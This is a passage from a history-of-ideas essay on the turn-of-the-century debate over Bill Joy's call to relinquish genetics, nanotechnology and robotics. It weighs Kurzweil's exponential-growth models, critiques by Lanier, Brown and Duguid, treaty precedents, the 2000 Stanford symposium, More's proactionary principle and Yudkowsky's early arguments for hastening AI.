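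He extended the law to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he thought was doubling every decade. On that basis he forecast about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate in the year 2000. That figure assumes that progress runs throughout each decade at the rate it reaches only at the decade's end. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general. Researchers can measure calculations per second per dollar, but not how many "years of progress" separate the printing press from the World Wide Web.

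Kurzweil also had to explain why a new method should always turn up. He said the pressure to find one rises as the old method nears its limits, but that pressure does not guarantee that anyone will find one. Airliners became steadily faster until the jet age, but passengers in 2026 fly no faster than passengers did in the 1960s.

### A model of growth that feeds on itself

Kurzweil backed the law with a small model of computing. The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In it, V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He began with two assumptions:

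1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), an exponential with a fixed doubling time of ln 2/(c₁c₂). If c₁c₂ is 0.35 a year, knowledge and computing power both double every two years.

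To explain why the doubling time had shrunk, Kurzweil added that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows at the rate c₂NV, which equals c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, so its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to spending. If spending doubles every ten years, a doubling time of two years shrinks to one year after a decade and to six months after another. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. The formula he gave for it in his 2001 essay was a slip, because its growth rate rises only linearly.

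Other assumptions that look equally modest lead to very different futures:

| Assumption | Equation | How knowledge grows |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the knowledge produces new knowledge twice as fast | dW/dt = kW | Exponentially, with a fixed doubling time |
| The same, and spending grows exponentially | dW/dt = ke^(ct)W | Faster than exponentially, with a shrinking doubling time |
| Twice the knowledge produces new knowledge four times as fast | dW/dt = kW² | To infinity at a definite date |
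| Twice the knowledge produces new knowledge only 41% faster | dW/dt = k√W | By a smaller percentage every year |
| Knowledge has a ceiling, M | dW/dt = kW(1 − W/M) | Along an S-curve |

Kurzweil rejected growth to infinity because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy. Some critics thought growth would level off. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection Hanson gathered in 1998, wrote that a "simple resistive term" removes any singularity and that such a term is always present in practice. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil answers that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curve will take to flatten.

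It is hard to tell exponential growth from the early part of an S-curve, because an S-curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the exponential rate. Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

A better test is whether progress gets harder. Kurzweil assumed that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, so c₂ is constant. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If c₂ falls at that pace, spending has to double every 13 years just to keep computing power growing at the same rate.

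Kurzweil's own figures support the same conclusion. In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. If c₂ had stayed constant, spending on computing would have risen by the same factor. But it rose from very little to about a trillion dollars a year, by his 2005 estimate, so each dollar must have bought much less growth than before.

So the curve kept rising because people kept spending more, and Kurzweil's model assumes that spending. He had reason to expect it, since people put more money into a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. But the spending depends on investors, customers and governments, who sometimes change their minds.

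Since Kurzweil drew his curve, the amount of computing that a dollar buys has kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time has stopped shrinking. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate at the time for one human brain, by about 2023. That year Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers cost about $1,600 and performed about 80 trillion standard-precision calculations a second, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/400 of what he had forecast. Counting the less precise calculations that are good enough for neural networks narrows the gap but does not close it.

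Some of his forecasts of particular products were less accurate. Kurzweil wrote in *Accelerating Intelligence* that computers would "disappear" by 2009, when glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recalls that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. Even if he had forecast the price of calculation perfectly, he could not have deduced from it when biologists would learn to reverse ageing, or whether people would want screens in their contact lenses.

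### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy in April 2000 with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused him of "tunnel vision" and argued that he saw technology as a threat to society that nobody could control because he looked at it apart from the people around it.

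Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, when industrial reactors were barely past the design stage, futurists predicted that reactors would become smaller and cheaper until every house had one. Enthusiasts foresaw the end of the power monopolies and of the city. Instead, Brown and Duguid wrote, environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators and treaties slowed nuclear power "to a crawl".

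Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable a year before they wrote. Then people in poor countries protested against patents held by the agricultural company Cargill, Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and consumers began boycotts. Today farmers plant modified crops across much of North and South America, most European countries grow none, and no company has brought the sterile seeds to market. This mixed outcome supports the idea of social shaping better than a total defeat for the industry would have.

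The nuclear case is less convincing as an answer to Vinge. Brown and Duguid overlooked cost, which would have kept reactors out of people's houses even without protests. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, whereas Vinge was thinking of advances that decide wars and markets. Nuclear weapons offered that kind of advantage, and nearly all the states that built them have kept them. Even so, treaties helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, so people had some influence over the spread of weapons too.

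It is an even weaker answer to Joy, who feared that small groups could develop GNR with little more than knowledge. A nuclear power station is large, expensive and easy to find, whereas a small group's laboratory could be unknown to the people who would protest against it.

Brown and Duguid were more persuasive about how futurists reason. They wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Futurists also follow one trend at a time and overlook what counteracts it. For example, they predicted that cheap communication would make distance irrelevant, but the people who built the technology kept crowding into Silicon Valley.

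Brown and Duguid also argued that predicting a disaster as certain can move people to prevent it. They said this had happened with Thomas Malthus's prediction that the population would outgrow its food supply and H. G. Wells's prediction that technology would crush society. They called these "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and thanked Joy for sounding another warning. The Malthus example is doubtful, since farmers raised their yields mainly to feed their families and make money.

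The Y2K bug, which they mention in passing, is a better example. Programmers repaired a lot of software before 1 January 2000 so it would not misread the new date, and little went wrong. But nobody stood to gain by leaving the bug in place. People who hear that a dangerous machine would make its owner rich may well respond differently.

Brown and Duguid also replied that intelligent machines were too remote to worry about. They judged computer science "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with the learning abilities, linguistic competence, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old child. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that Toyota was apparently thinking of replacing some of its robots with people. Because programs were good at what people do badly, they saw them as complements to people, not rivals.

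By 2026 the part about language had proved badly wrong. Programs now converse on almost any subject, write working software and solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists. They also learn, but developers train language models on trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from some tens of millions. Robots' bodies have improved more slowly than their conversation. Brown and Duguid's judgement that useful molecular machines were decades away has held up so far.

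Brown and Duguid expected future progress to be as slow as past progress, a mistake Kurzweil called the "intuitive linear" view. Their argument that society shapes technology doesn't depend on that forecast, but the forecast made it more reassuring. The forces that slowed nuclear power took decades to gather. Chatbots went from a curiosity to a habit for a large part of the world's population in a few years, which gave courts and regulators much less time to respond.

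### Lanier's half a manifesto

Lanier objected to the way the believers thought as well as to what they predicted. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) he attacked a creed that he called "cybernetic totalism", after cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. He attributed six beliefs to it:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
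3. Subjective experience does not exist or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwin's theory of evolution is the best explanation of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's Law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Computers will soon overwhelm everything else, people included, perhaps in about 2020.

Lanier was willing to describe people as information, or as a gene's way of making more genes, as long as nobody treated this as the only description. Harvey Blume complained in The American Prospect that most respondents ignored this objection to totalism and argued about practical matters. But only the practical claims bear on inevitability, and they are easier to test. Lanier himself asked readers to judge his case against the sixth belief separately from the rest.

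#### Does software improve as hardware does?

Lanier wrote that the "Great Shame" of computer science was its failure to write much better software as computers grew faster. Ten years earlier his laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and his new one, though far faster, took all night. One reason he gave was that many problems take more than twice as long to solve when they double in size. Programmers also have to build on old code that nobody can afford to replace, and software is brittle: it "breaks before it bends". If the previous half-century was any guide, he argued, computers would never become the brilliant engineers of the Singularity stories, and people would spend their lives maintaining bad software on a "planet of helpdesks".

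George Dyson, a historian of technology, answered that bad code was a reason to expect living machines. In a comment that McCarty quoted in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (2000), Dyson recalled John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. He thought constant crashes would push software toward the fault tolerance that had served molecular biology so well.

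Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that Lanier should try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. A speech-recognition program that cost $5,000 in 1985 recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001 a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said that teams of three or four did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen people a year or more, which roughly fits that estimate.

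These figures disprove Lanier's half-joking suggestion that software was getting worse, but they support his main point. Over thirty years, doubling every year multiplies hardware performance by about a billion, while doubling every six years multiplies programmers' productivity by 32.

Kurzweil therefore needed another source of intelligent software, and he proposed to copy the brain. He cited Lloyd Watts, whose software modelled more than a dozen of the brain's auditory regions and could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He added that the software need not be brittle, because programs such as neural networks organise themselves, so nobody has to write out every rule.

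He was right about self-organising programs. Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", and the AI of the 2020s is statistical. Its developers adjust billions of numbers by training and write comparatively little of its behaviour by hand. Lanier had also mocked colleagues who hoped a neural network running on Linux would grow huge and fast enough to rewrite its own operating system. By 2026 engineers had built huge neural networks, largely thanks to faster chips, and people were using them to write a good deal of software.

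However, this success owed little to detailed copies of the brain, so Kurzweil predicted the result more accurately than the method. Lanier had also qualified his claim. He wrote that faster hardware would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and researchers did need new ideas about how to design and train the networks.

#### Who picks the points?

Lanier heard Kurzweil speak in Atlanta soon after finishing the manifesto. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist, he wrote, could draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also noted that dinosaurs had grown larger and larger, but not without limit.

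Kurzweil answered that the trend became clearer as he added more machines to his charts. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some device from 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. On the comparison with dinosaurs, he argued that better performance for the price always helps a technology, while greater size does not always help an animal.

This answers the charge for computing, where Kurzweil had a fixed measure and dozens of machines, and a critic could check his results by adding more. It does not answer the charge for his broader charts, which ran from the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, to modern inventions. For those charts he had to decide what counted as a milestone, and people remember many more recent milestones than distant ones. A list made that way will seem to show change speeding up toward the present, even if it did not.

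Lanier's best example was a 1966 prediction that he attributed to *Time* magazine. It held that by 2000 automation would have advanced so far that no American would need to work, and everyone would receive a comfortable income by post. Lanier pointed out that technology and productivity had kept growing exponentially, but the leisure never came. He suggested several reasons, including the public's rejection of nuclear energy, growing inequality, and a work ethic entrenched by law and habit. Kurzweil replied that one wrong prediction did not discredit all discussion of trends. That is true, but it doesn't address Lanier's point, which was that *Time* could be right about the trend and still be wrong about how people would live.

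#### Do people make the machines look clever?

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. Lanier observed that this could happen because the machine had become more like a person or because the person had become more like a machine. He thought small tests of this kind took place whenever people put up with stupid software. For example, Americans borrowed money they did not need because doing so improved the credit ratings that programs calculated for them. He wrote that they were making themselves stupid "in order to make the computer software seem smart".

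Kurzweil treated this as a mistake about the annual Turing-test contest, which he said restricted the conversation to narrow subjects. He was right that nobody had yet passed the test as Turing described it, but this was his weakest reply to any of Lanier's points, because Lanier was talking about credit ratings and Kurzweil's answer did not mention them.

It also has the most to do with who is in charge. A simple formula with no intelligence changed how the borrowers lived, because they adapted to it much as Winner had described people adjusting their goals to their tools.

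Lanier overreached when he concluded that there was no difference between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of bad software. If a machine impresses a judge more than it used to, either the machine improved or the judge's standards fell. Other tests can distinguish the two, such as whether a program runs or whether a proof-checker accepts each step of a proof. AI systems have since passed many such tests, and lower human standards don't explain that. Lanier's suspicion remains reasonable where the only evidence is that a user was satisfied.

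### When people act on the forecast

Lanier thought that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". If people believe that machines will decide the future, they stop taking responsibility for it, and the result looks the same as if machines had decided. In comments that McCarty quoted, Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers Lanier had criticised, wondered whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or feared it might come true. He suggested that the best reading of Lanier was that the totalists are wrong, but that people who take them seriously could end up building something else that is evil.

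Kurzweil denied that he believed in fate. He corrected Lanier's dates, expecting sufficiently powerful hardware in 2020, the software in about 2030 and the Singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. He wrote that no "particular story is inevitable" and claimed only that evolution would continue to accelerate. He thought Lanier would agree that "our destiny is in our hands", but he counted technology as part of "our hands". Earlier in 2001 he had written that progress would "literally get out of our control". In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he looked forward to the time when technology "takes full control of its own progression". In his view, then, people could choose what to do with technology but not how fast it advances.

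Fisher and Severini find the same disagreement in the AI debates of the 2020s. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and they argue that the two camps differ less about the technology than about history. The camps disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovations arrive faster than the obstacles to further progress. The American historian Henry Adams was already looking for a law of progress in the 1900s. He used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

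Fisher and Severini see Kurzweil's influence in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming future "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft distances himself from the Singularity in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but they think he still treats exponential growth as something technology does by itself. They suspect that Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments may have indirectly influenced even Bostrom, who rejected them and relied on surveys of experts, because many of those experts had absorbed the same ideas.

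Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the debate does not depend on questions with scientific answers. Economists can measure whether research is getting harder, and some of the sceptical claims that Fisher and Severini repeat have since been tested. They report the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that a system trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans, but AI systems have now proved theorems that no mathematician had proved. However, these proofs are weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or building firms will change, which is closer to what the sceptical economists were asking.

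Fisher and Severini's most useful contribution is to connect belief in inevitability with Vinge's argument from competition. A company or government that believes someone will soon build a human-level AI has a strong reason to build it first. If such an AI becomes inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Brown and Duguid had hoped that a frightening forecast would bring people together to prevent what it predicted, but it can also make them race to build the technology if each of them sees something to gain as well as a danger.

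Fisher and Severini hope that governments and companies would have more room to make their own choices if they understood how uncertain these forecasts are. That might be true if the doubt were widely shared, but a company that stopped believing in the race while its rivals continued would be in the same position as Vinge's example of a single country with a ban.

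## Should the research be stopped, slowed or hastened?

Joy thought people could still change course if they gave up some kinds of research. Many of the technologists who replied agreed that the dangers were real but rejected his remedy. Kurzweil wanted to ban a few dangerous designs and keep the fields that might produce them. Max More thought a general halt would be both impossible and wrong. Yudkowsky wanted to speed up work on AI because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world unless a superintelligence came first. They disagreed partly about facts, such as whether anyone could enforce a ban, and partly about how to weigh the lives of existing people against the survival of the species.

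### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy chose relinquishment after ruling out two other ways to survive GNR. One was to leave the Earth. People might spread through the galaxy with the help of self-copying probes, and if Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of change, they might need to start by the middle of the century. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, most of humanity. He also expected the colonists to take their problems with them, and the probes would be the kind of self-copying machine he wanted people to escape.

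The other way was to build a shield, and Drexler had proposed one made of defensive nanomachines that would protect living things much as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that the system might develop an autoimmune fault and attack the living things. He thought that nobody could build shields against GNR in time, and that developing the shields would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He also recalled the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought that a national shield was nonsense, but that a very expensive local one might let through only a few per cent of the missiles. That failure rate would be bad enough with nuclear weapons, and it would be worse with devices that can copy themselves.

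Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", though he did not list the kinds. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without asking for anything in return. By his account, the United States realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so it would be safer not to create them. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed.

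Joy thought that checking whether people had really given up GNR would be difficult but possible. Checking is harder when forbidden work closely resembles permitted work. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear technology fairly well, and bomb tests left radioactivity that anyone could measure. GNR has no such division, so inspectors would have to examine companies' laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom and that companies would want to protect their trade secrets. He suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property in return for openness. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if doing so seriously harmed them.

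### How good was the precedent?

When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States gave up little, because it could deter its enemies with nuclear weapons and no American industry depended on selling germ weapons. A country that renounced genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would lose medicines and whole industries as well as weapons. Joy knew that companies were doing most of the research, but he treated this mainly as a problem for inspectors. The companies' involvement also makes governments less likely to agree to a ban.

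The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Joy mentioned none of this, although his source on the treaty was a talk by Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose team had traced the outbreak to the facility.

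The treaty that the Soviet Union breached did not provide for inspections, so the breach does not prove that inspections fail. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly to protect its companies' confidential information. Joy had foreseen this conflict over trade secrets, which arose even for weapons that almost every government had renounced.

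The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under rules that let companies protect their secrets, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. But Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, attacked a town with the nerve agent sarin four years later. A treaty that prevents most violations is worth having if each violation kills dozens or hundreds of people. Joy, however, feared devices that could destroy the biosphere after a single escape, so a ban on them would have to work almost perfectly.

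### The Stanford symposium

Soon after Joy's essay appeared, he met several of his critics at Stanford University. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised a symposium there for 1 April 2000 on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Besides Joy, the speakers were:

- Kurzweil and Moravec;
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist;
- John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that evolve by selection;
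- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*;
- Frank Drake, who searched for radio signals from other civilisations.

An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800.

Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel. One attendee took him to mean that he had invited no opponents of technology, leaving Joy to represent them alone. Mike Linksvayer, who was also there, corrected this on the Extropians list, saying that Hofstadter had left out people who believe intelligence requires a biological brain. The speakers therefore assumed that machines could become intelligent, but disagreed about when. Holland compared the field to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without a good enough theory.

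Linksvayer counted Koza with Joy in favour of relinquishment, and Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil against it. In his summary, Joy argued that the world contains millions of dangerously disturbed people, and that if only a few of them could make a highly infectious pathogen in a basement, everyone would be doomed. Craig Kaplan's notes, which appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), record Merkle's reply that people who stop doing research stop understanding what they are talking about, that bad actors will get the technology anyway, and that it can save lives. Merkle also proposed asking whether a technology mainly helps attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. When Joy asked which kind nanotechnology was, Merkle avoided the question, according to the Ceptual Institute report.

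Moravec, who gave the fullest answer, put the possibility of halting the technologies at "essentially zero", because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at the expense of another. He pointed out that anyone can learn to make dynamite or a fertiliser bomb, and that this knowledge spreads from person to person much like something that copies itself. Bombings still happen, but societies have found ways to limit them. He compared these defences to immune systems, which evolved only after some organisms began to eat others. If someone released an engineered disease, he said, there might be "considerable damage", but a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had created it.

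The Covid-19 pandemic was a fair test of how quickly people can respond to a new disease. Researchers designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. This supports Moravec's confidence that the world would mobilise. But the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, even though the virus killed only about one in a hundred of the people it infected. Immune systems could evolve only because some organisms survived each attack, and Joy was worried about attacks that might leave no survivors.

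Holland's position was closer to a compromise. He recalled that the Manhattan Project had raised similar dangers and that people had dealt with them by setting up bodies to regulate and discuss the work. He said the important thing was to avoid mistakes so big that nobody could recover from them. Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy stopped all work on computers because of the harm they might do, but half an hour later he conceded that going ahead at full speed with everything was probably naive.

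### Banning designs instead of fields

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) turned that concession into a policy. He thought people should give up some technology, and that he and Joy differed about how much. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to renounce entire fields. Kurzweil objected that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it resulted from a trend toward smaller parts in every kind of technology, and many unconnected groups were working on it for different purposes.

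To show how closely good and bad uses of technology depend on each other, Kurzweil quoted "one observer" who had written that nobody can have modern medicine without chemistry, physics, computer science and the rich industrial society that supports them. He revealed that the observer was Kaczynski only after the quotation, as he had in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers were entangled, but thought the benefits were far greater.

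Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs. He took his main example from guidelines proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid machines that carry the instructions for copying themselves. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to receive those instructions from a secure central computer. If some machines escaped, the operator could stop them from multiplying by no longer sending the instructions.

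When Linksvayer heard about the broadcast architecture at Stanford, he objected that someone who broke into the system could send the machines bad instructions. He thought it simpler and safer to build a machine that does one task a set number of times and then permanently stops working. Kurzweil acknowledged that the architecture also cannot be applied to ordinary biology, because living cells carry their own instructions. Designers of engineered microbes would need other safeguards.

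Fine-grained relinquishment keeps most of the benefits and gives inspectors something definite to look for. But it restrains only people who accept the rules, so Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. His plan would therefore also reduce privacy, and he admitted that balancing privacy against protection would be one of many profound challenges.

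He argued that a wider ban would be worse than useless, because research would continue underground and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This underestimates how much working in secret slows research. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and no scruples, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The Soviet programme, with a superpower's resources, achieved much more. Bans seem to hinder small groups, which worried Joy most, more than they hinder determined governments.

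Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. They copy themselves, and people at first feared that they would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He accepted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone but thought this made his case stronger, because people would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat. However, a more intense response would not necessarily give them more time. An engineer can send a repair to millions of computers in a day and restore a ruined one from a copy, but nobody can do either for human bodies.

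The best example of fine-grained relinquishment so far comes from biology. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and chemists had begun to consider how to build a bacterium entirely from mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They said that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working toward that goal and gave it up, but the group saw no reason to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Their position draws the distinction Kurzweil wanted and also meets Joy's demand that scientists leave some knowledge alone. This case was easier than most that Joy had in mind, because mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and no company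 was making money from them.

### Would a halt be wrong even if it worked?

Max More considered Joy's proposal immoral as well as impractical. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, May 2000), he replied that six billion people, many of whom badly needed new medicines, would never all agree to a halt. If only some did, responsible people would disarm while power passed to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on defences.

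More began his ethical argument with ageing. He called the death of one person after another a "serial extinction" of humanity, which people accept only because they are used to it. He argued that anyone who held back research that might end ageing would share responsibility for those deaths. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy made his own wager look attractive by ignoring the billions of people new technology could help and by assuming that relinquishment would work. More put its chances of working at "practically zero", though he gave little more evidence for his estimate than Joy gave for his.

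More also wrote that mere survival was not enough for him. Even if relinquishment made survival more likely, he argued, it might not be the most ethical choice for someone who values knowledge and growth. This is a coherent view about one's own life, since people may risk their lives for something they care about, but it is much harder to defend when the risk falls on everyone, including people who don't share his values.

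Four years later More turned his position into a general rule, which he set out in *The Proactionary Principle* and based largely on a meeting the Extropy Institute held in 2004. By November 2005 he was offering it as a replacement for the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back an activity that may do serious harm even if the harm is unproven. Under the wording that Fight Aging! reprinted, decision makers should count the harm a restriction does, including the opportunities people lose, rely on science instead of popular fears, and keep any restriction proportionate.

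These are sensible corrections to a rule that counts only the risks of acting. But More went on to rank threats, and his ranking gives no clear answer about superintelligence. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* puts immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible effects above temporary ones. In 2005 a hostile superintelligence ranked low on the first two criteria, because it was distant and uncertain, but high on the third, because human extinction is irreversible. More did not say which criterion should take precedence.

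Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment because he thought nobody could foresee which technologies to give up. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. If people could not decide that after a century of driving, he argued, they could not judge a technology before it existed. But people can see that cars should have had seat belts earlier without deciding whether cars were good overall. Someone who cannot predict a technology's effects also cannot promise that it is safe.

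In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Dertouzos compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or kill an enemy. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses stayed about constant because the ratio of good to evil people did. But a constant ratio is little comfort if each evil person can do more harm than before. Suppose one person in a hundred million would kill everyone if they could. In 2000 there would have been about 60 such people. They could do only limited damage with axes, but Joy feared that new technology would let each of them start a plague.

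### McKibben's "Enough"

The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to stop the research for a different reason. In *Enough* (2003), he warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could each take people past "a point of no return", after which life might lose its meaning. The bookseller Powell's summarizes his thesis as saying that people "cannot forever grow in reach and power" and must learn to say that they have enough. Joy would presumably have accepted GNR if someone had made it safe, but McKibben objected to it even if it succeeded.

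McKibben's strongest argument was about freedom. He called these the most "anti-choice" technologies anyone had thought of. If some parents paid to make their children more intelligent, others would feel forced to do the same to keep up. The children would then live with abilities and perhaps temperaments someone else had chosen. The science writer Ronald Bailey, in *Enough already*, called McKibben's book a foolish case against innovation. McKibben's argument is nevertheless of the same kind as Vinge's, since in both, competition leads people to a result they might all have preferred to avoid.

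McKibben had to show that societies can stop, and one of his examples was Japan, which largely gave up firearms in the seventeenth century. This lasted about two hundred years, while a single government ruled the islands and kept most foreigners out. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan had to open its ports. The example shows that people can give up a powerful technology, but also that others who have kept it may coerce them.

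### The case for haste

In February 2001 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that the threats Joy described were all "more or less real", but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. He drew the opposite conclusion from the same threats, for two reasons.

One argument for hastening the research was that 150,000 people die every day, as Yudkowsky (2000) noted in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He hoped that a friendly superintelligence could end death, disease and poverty. If it could, each year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths. He added that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive.

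His other reason was that delay might kill everyone. He argued that sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that "we can only choose which will come first". Waiting a generation would leave the next one with the same choice. A superintelligence, unlike a superweapon, might at least have a conscience.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when nanotechnology, AI and the copying of human minds into computers would arrive if work continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough interfered. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and mind copying in 2040. At that pace, he expected nanotechnology to come first and lead to a war that might kill everyone, because large organisations would race to develop weapons and then use them at once for blackmail or attack. He therefore set 2010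 as the target date for a seed AI and said 2005 would be better. He chose AI because he thought money and effort could speed it up by ten years, whereas copying minds was too far behind. In case nanotechnology still came first, he suggested designing space stations in advance so that some people might survive.

He refused to try to slow nanotechnology down, under a rule he called Nonsuppression. He thought that if democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states and terrorists would develop it. Some people feared AI more than nanotechnology, and if each group tried to suppress the other's work, neither would get anywhere. A law against nanotechnology would also make it easier to pass laws against AI, and AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. He compared suppression to trying "to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He did favour preventing the spread of dangerous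 technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky supposed that nanotechnology would mean disaster if it came before AI. On that assumption, the chance of a good outcome is the chance that AI comes first multiplied by the chance that this AI is benevolent. Haste therefore helps only if it raises the first chance by a larger factor than it lowers the second. For example, careful researchers with a 30% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of building a benevolent AI would have a 24% chance of success. If hurrying doubled the first chance to 60% but halved the second to 40%, the chance of success would still be 24%.

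Yudkowsky worried less about benevolence at that time because he thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical. He wrote that creating something better might be a goal worth sharing even if it was certain to exterminate humanity, because such a death would be less pointless than dying of old age. He later lost confidence that superior minds would be ethical, which removed much of his reason to hurry.

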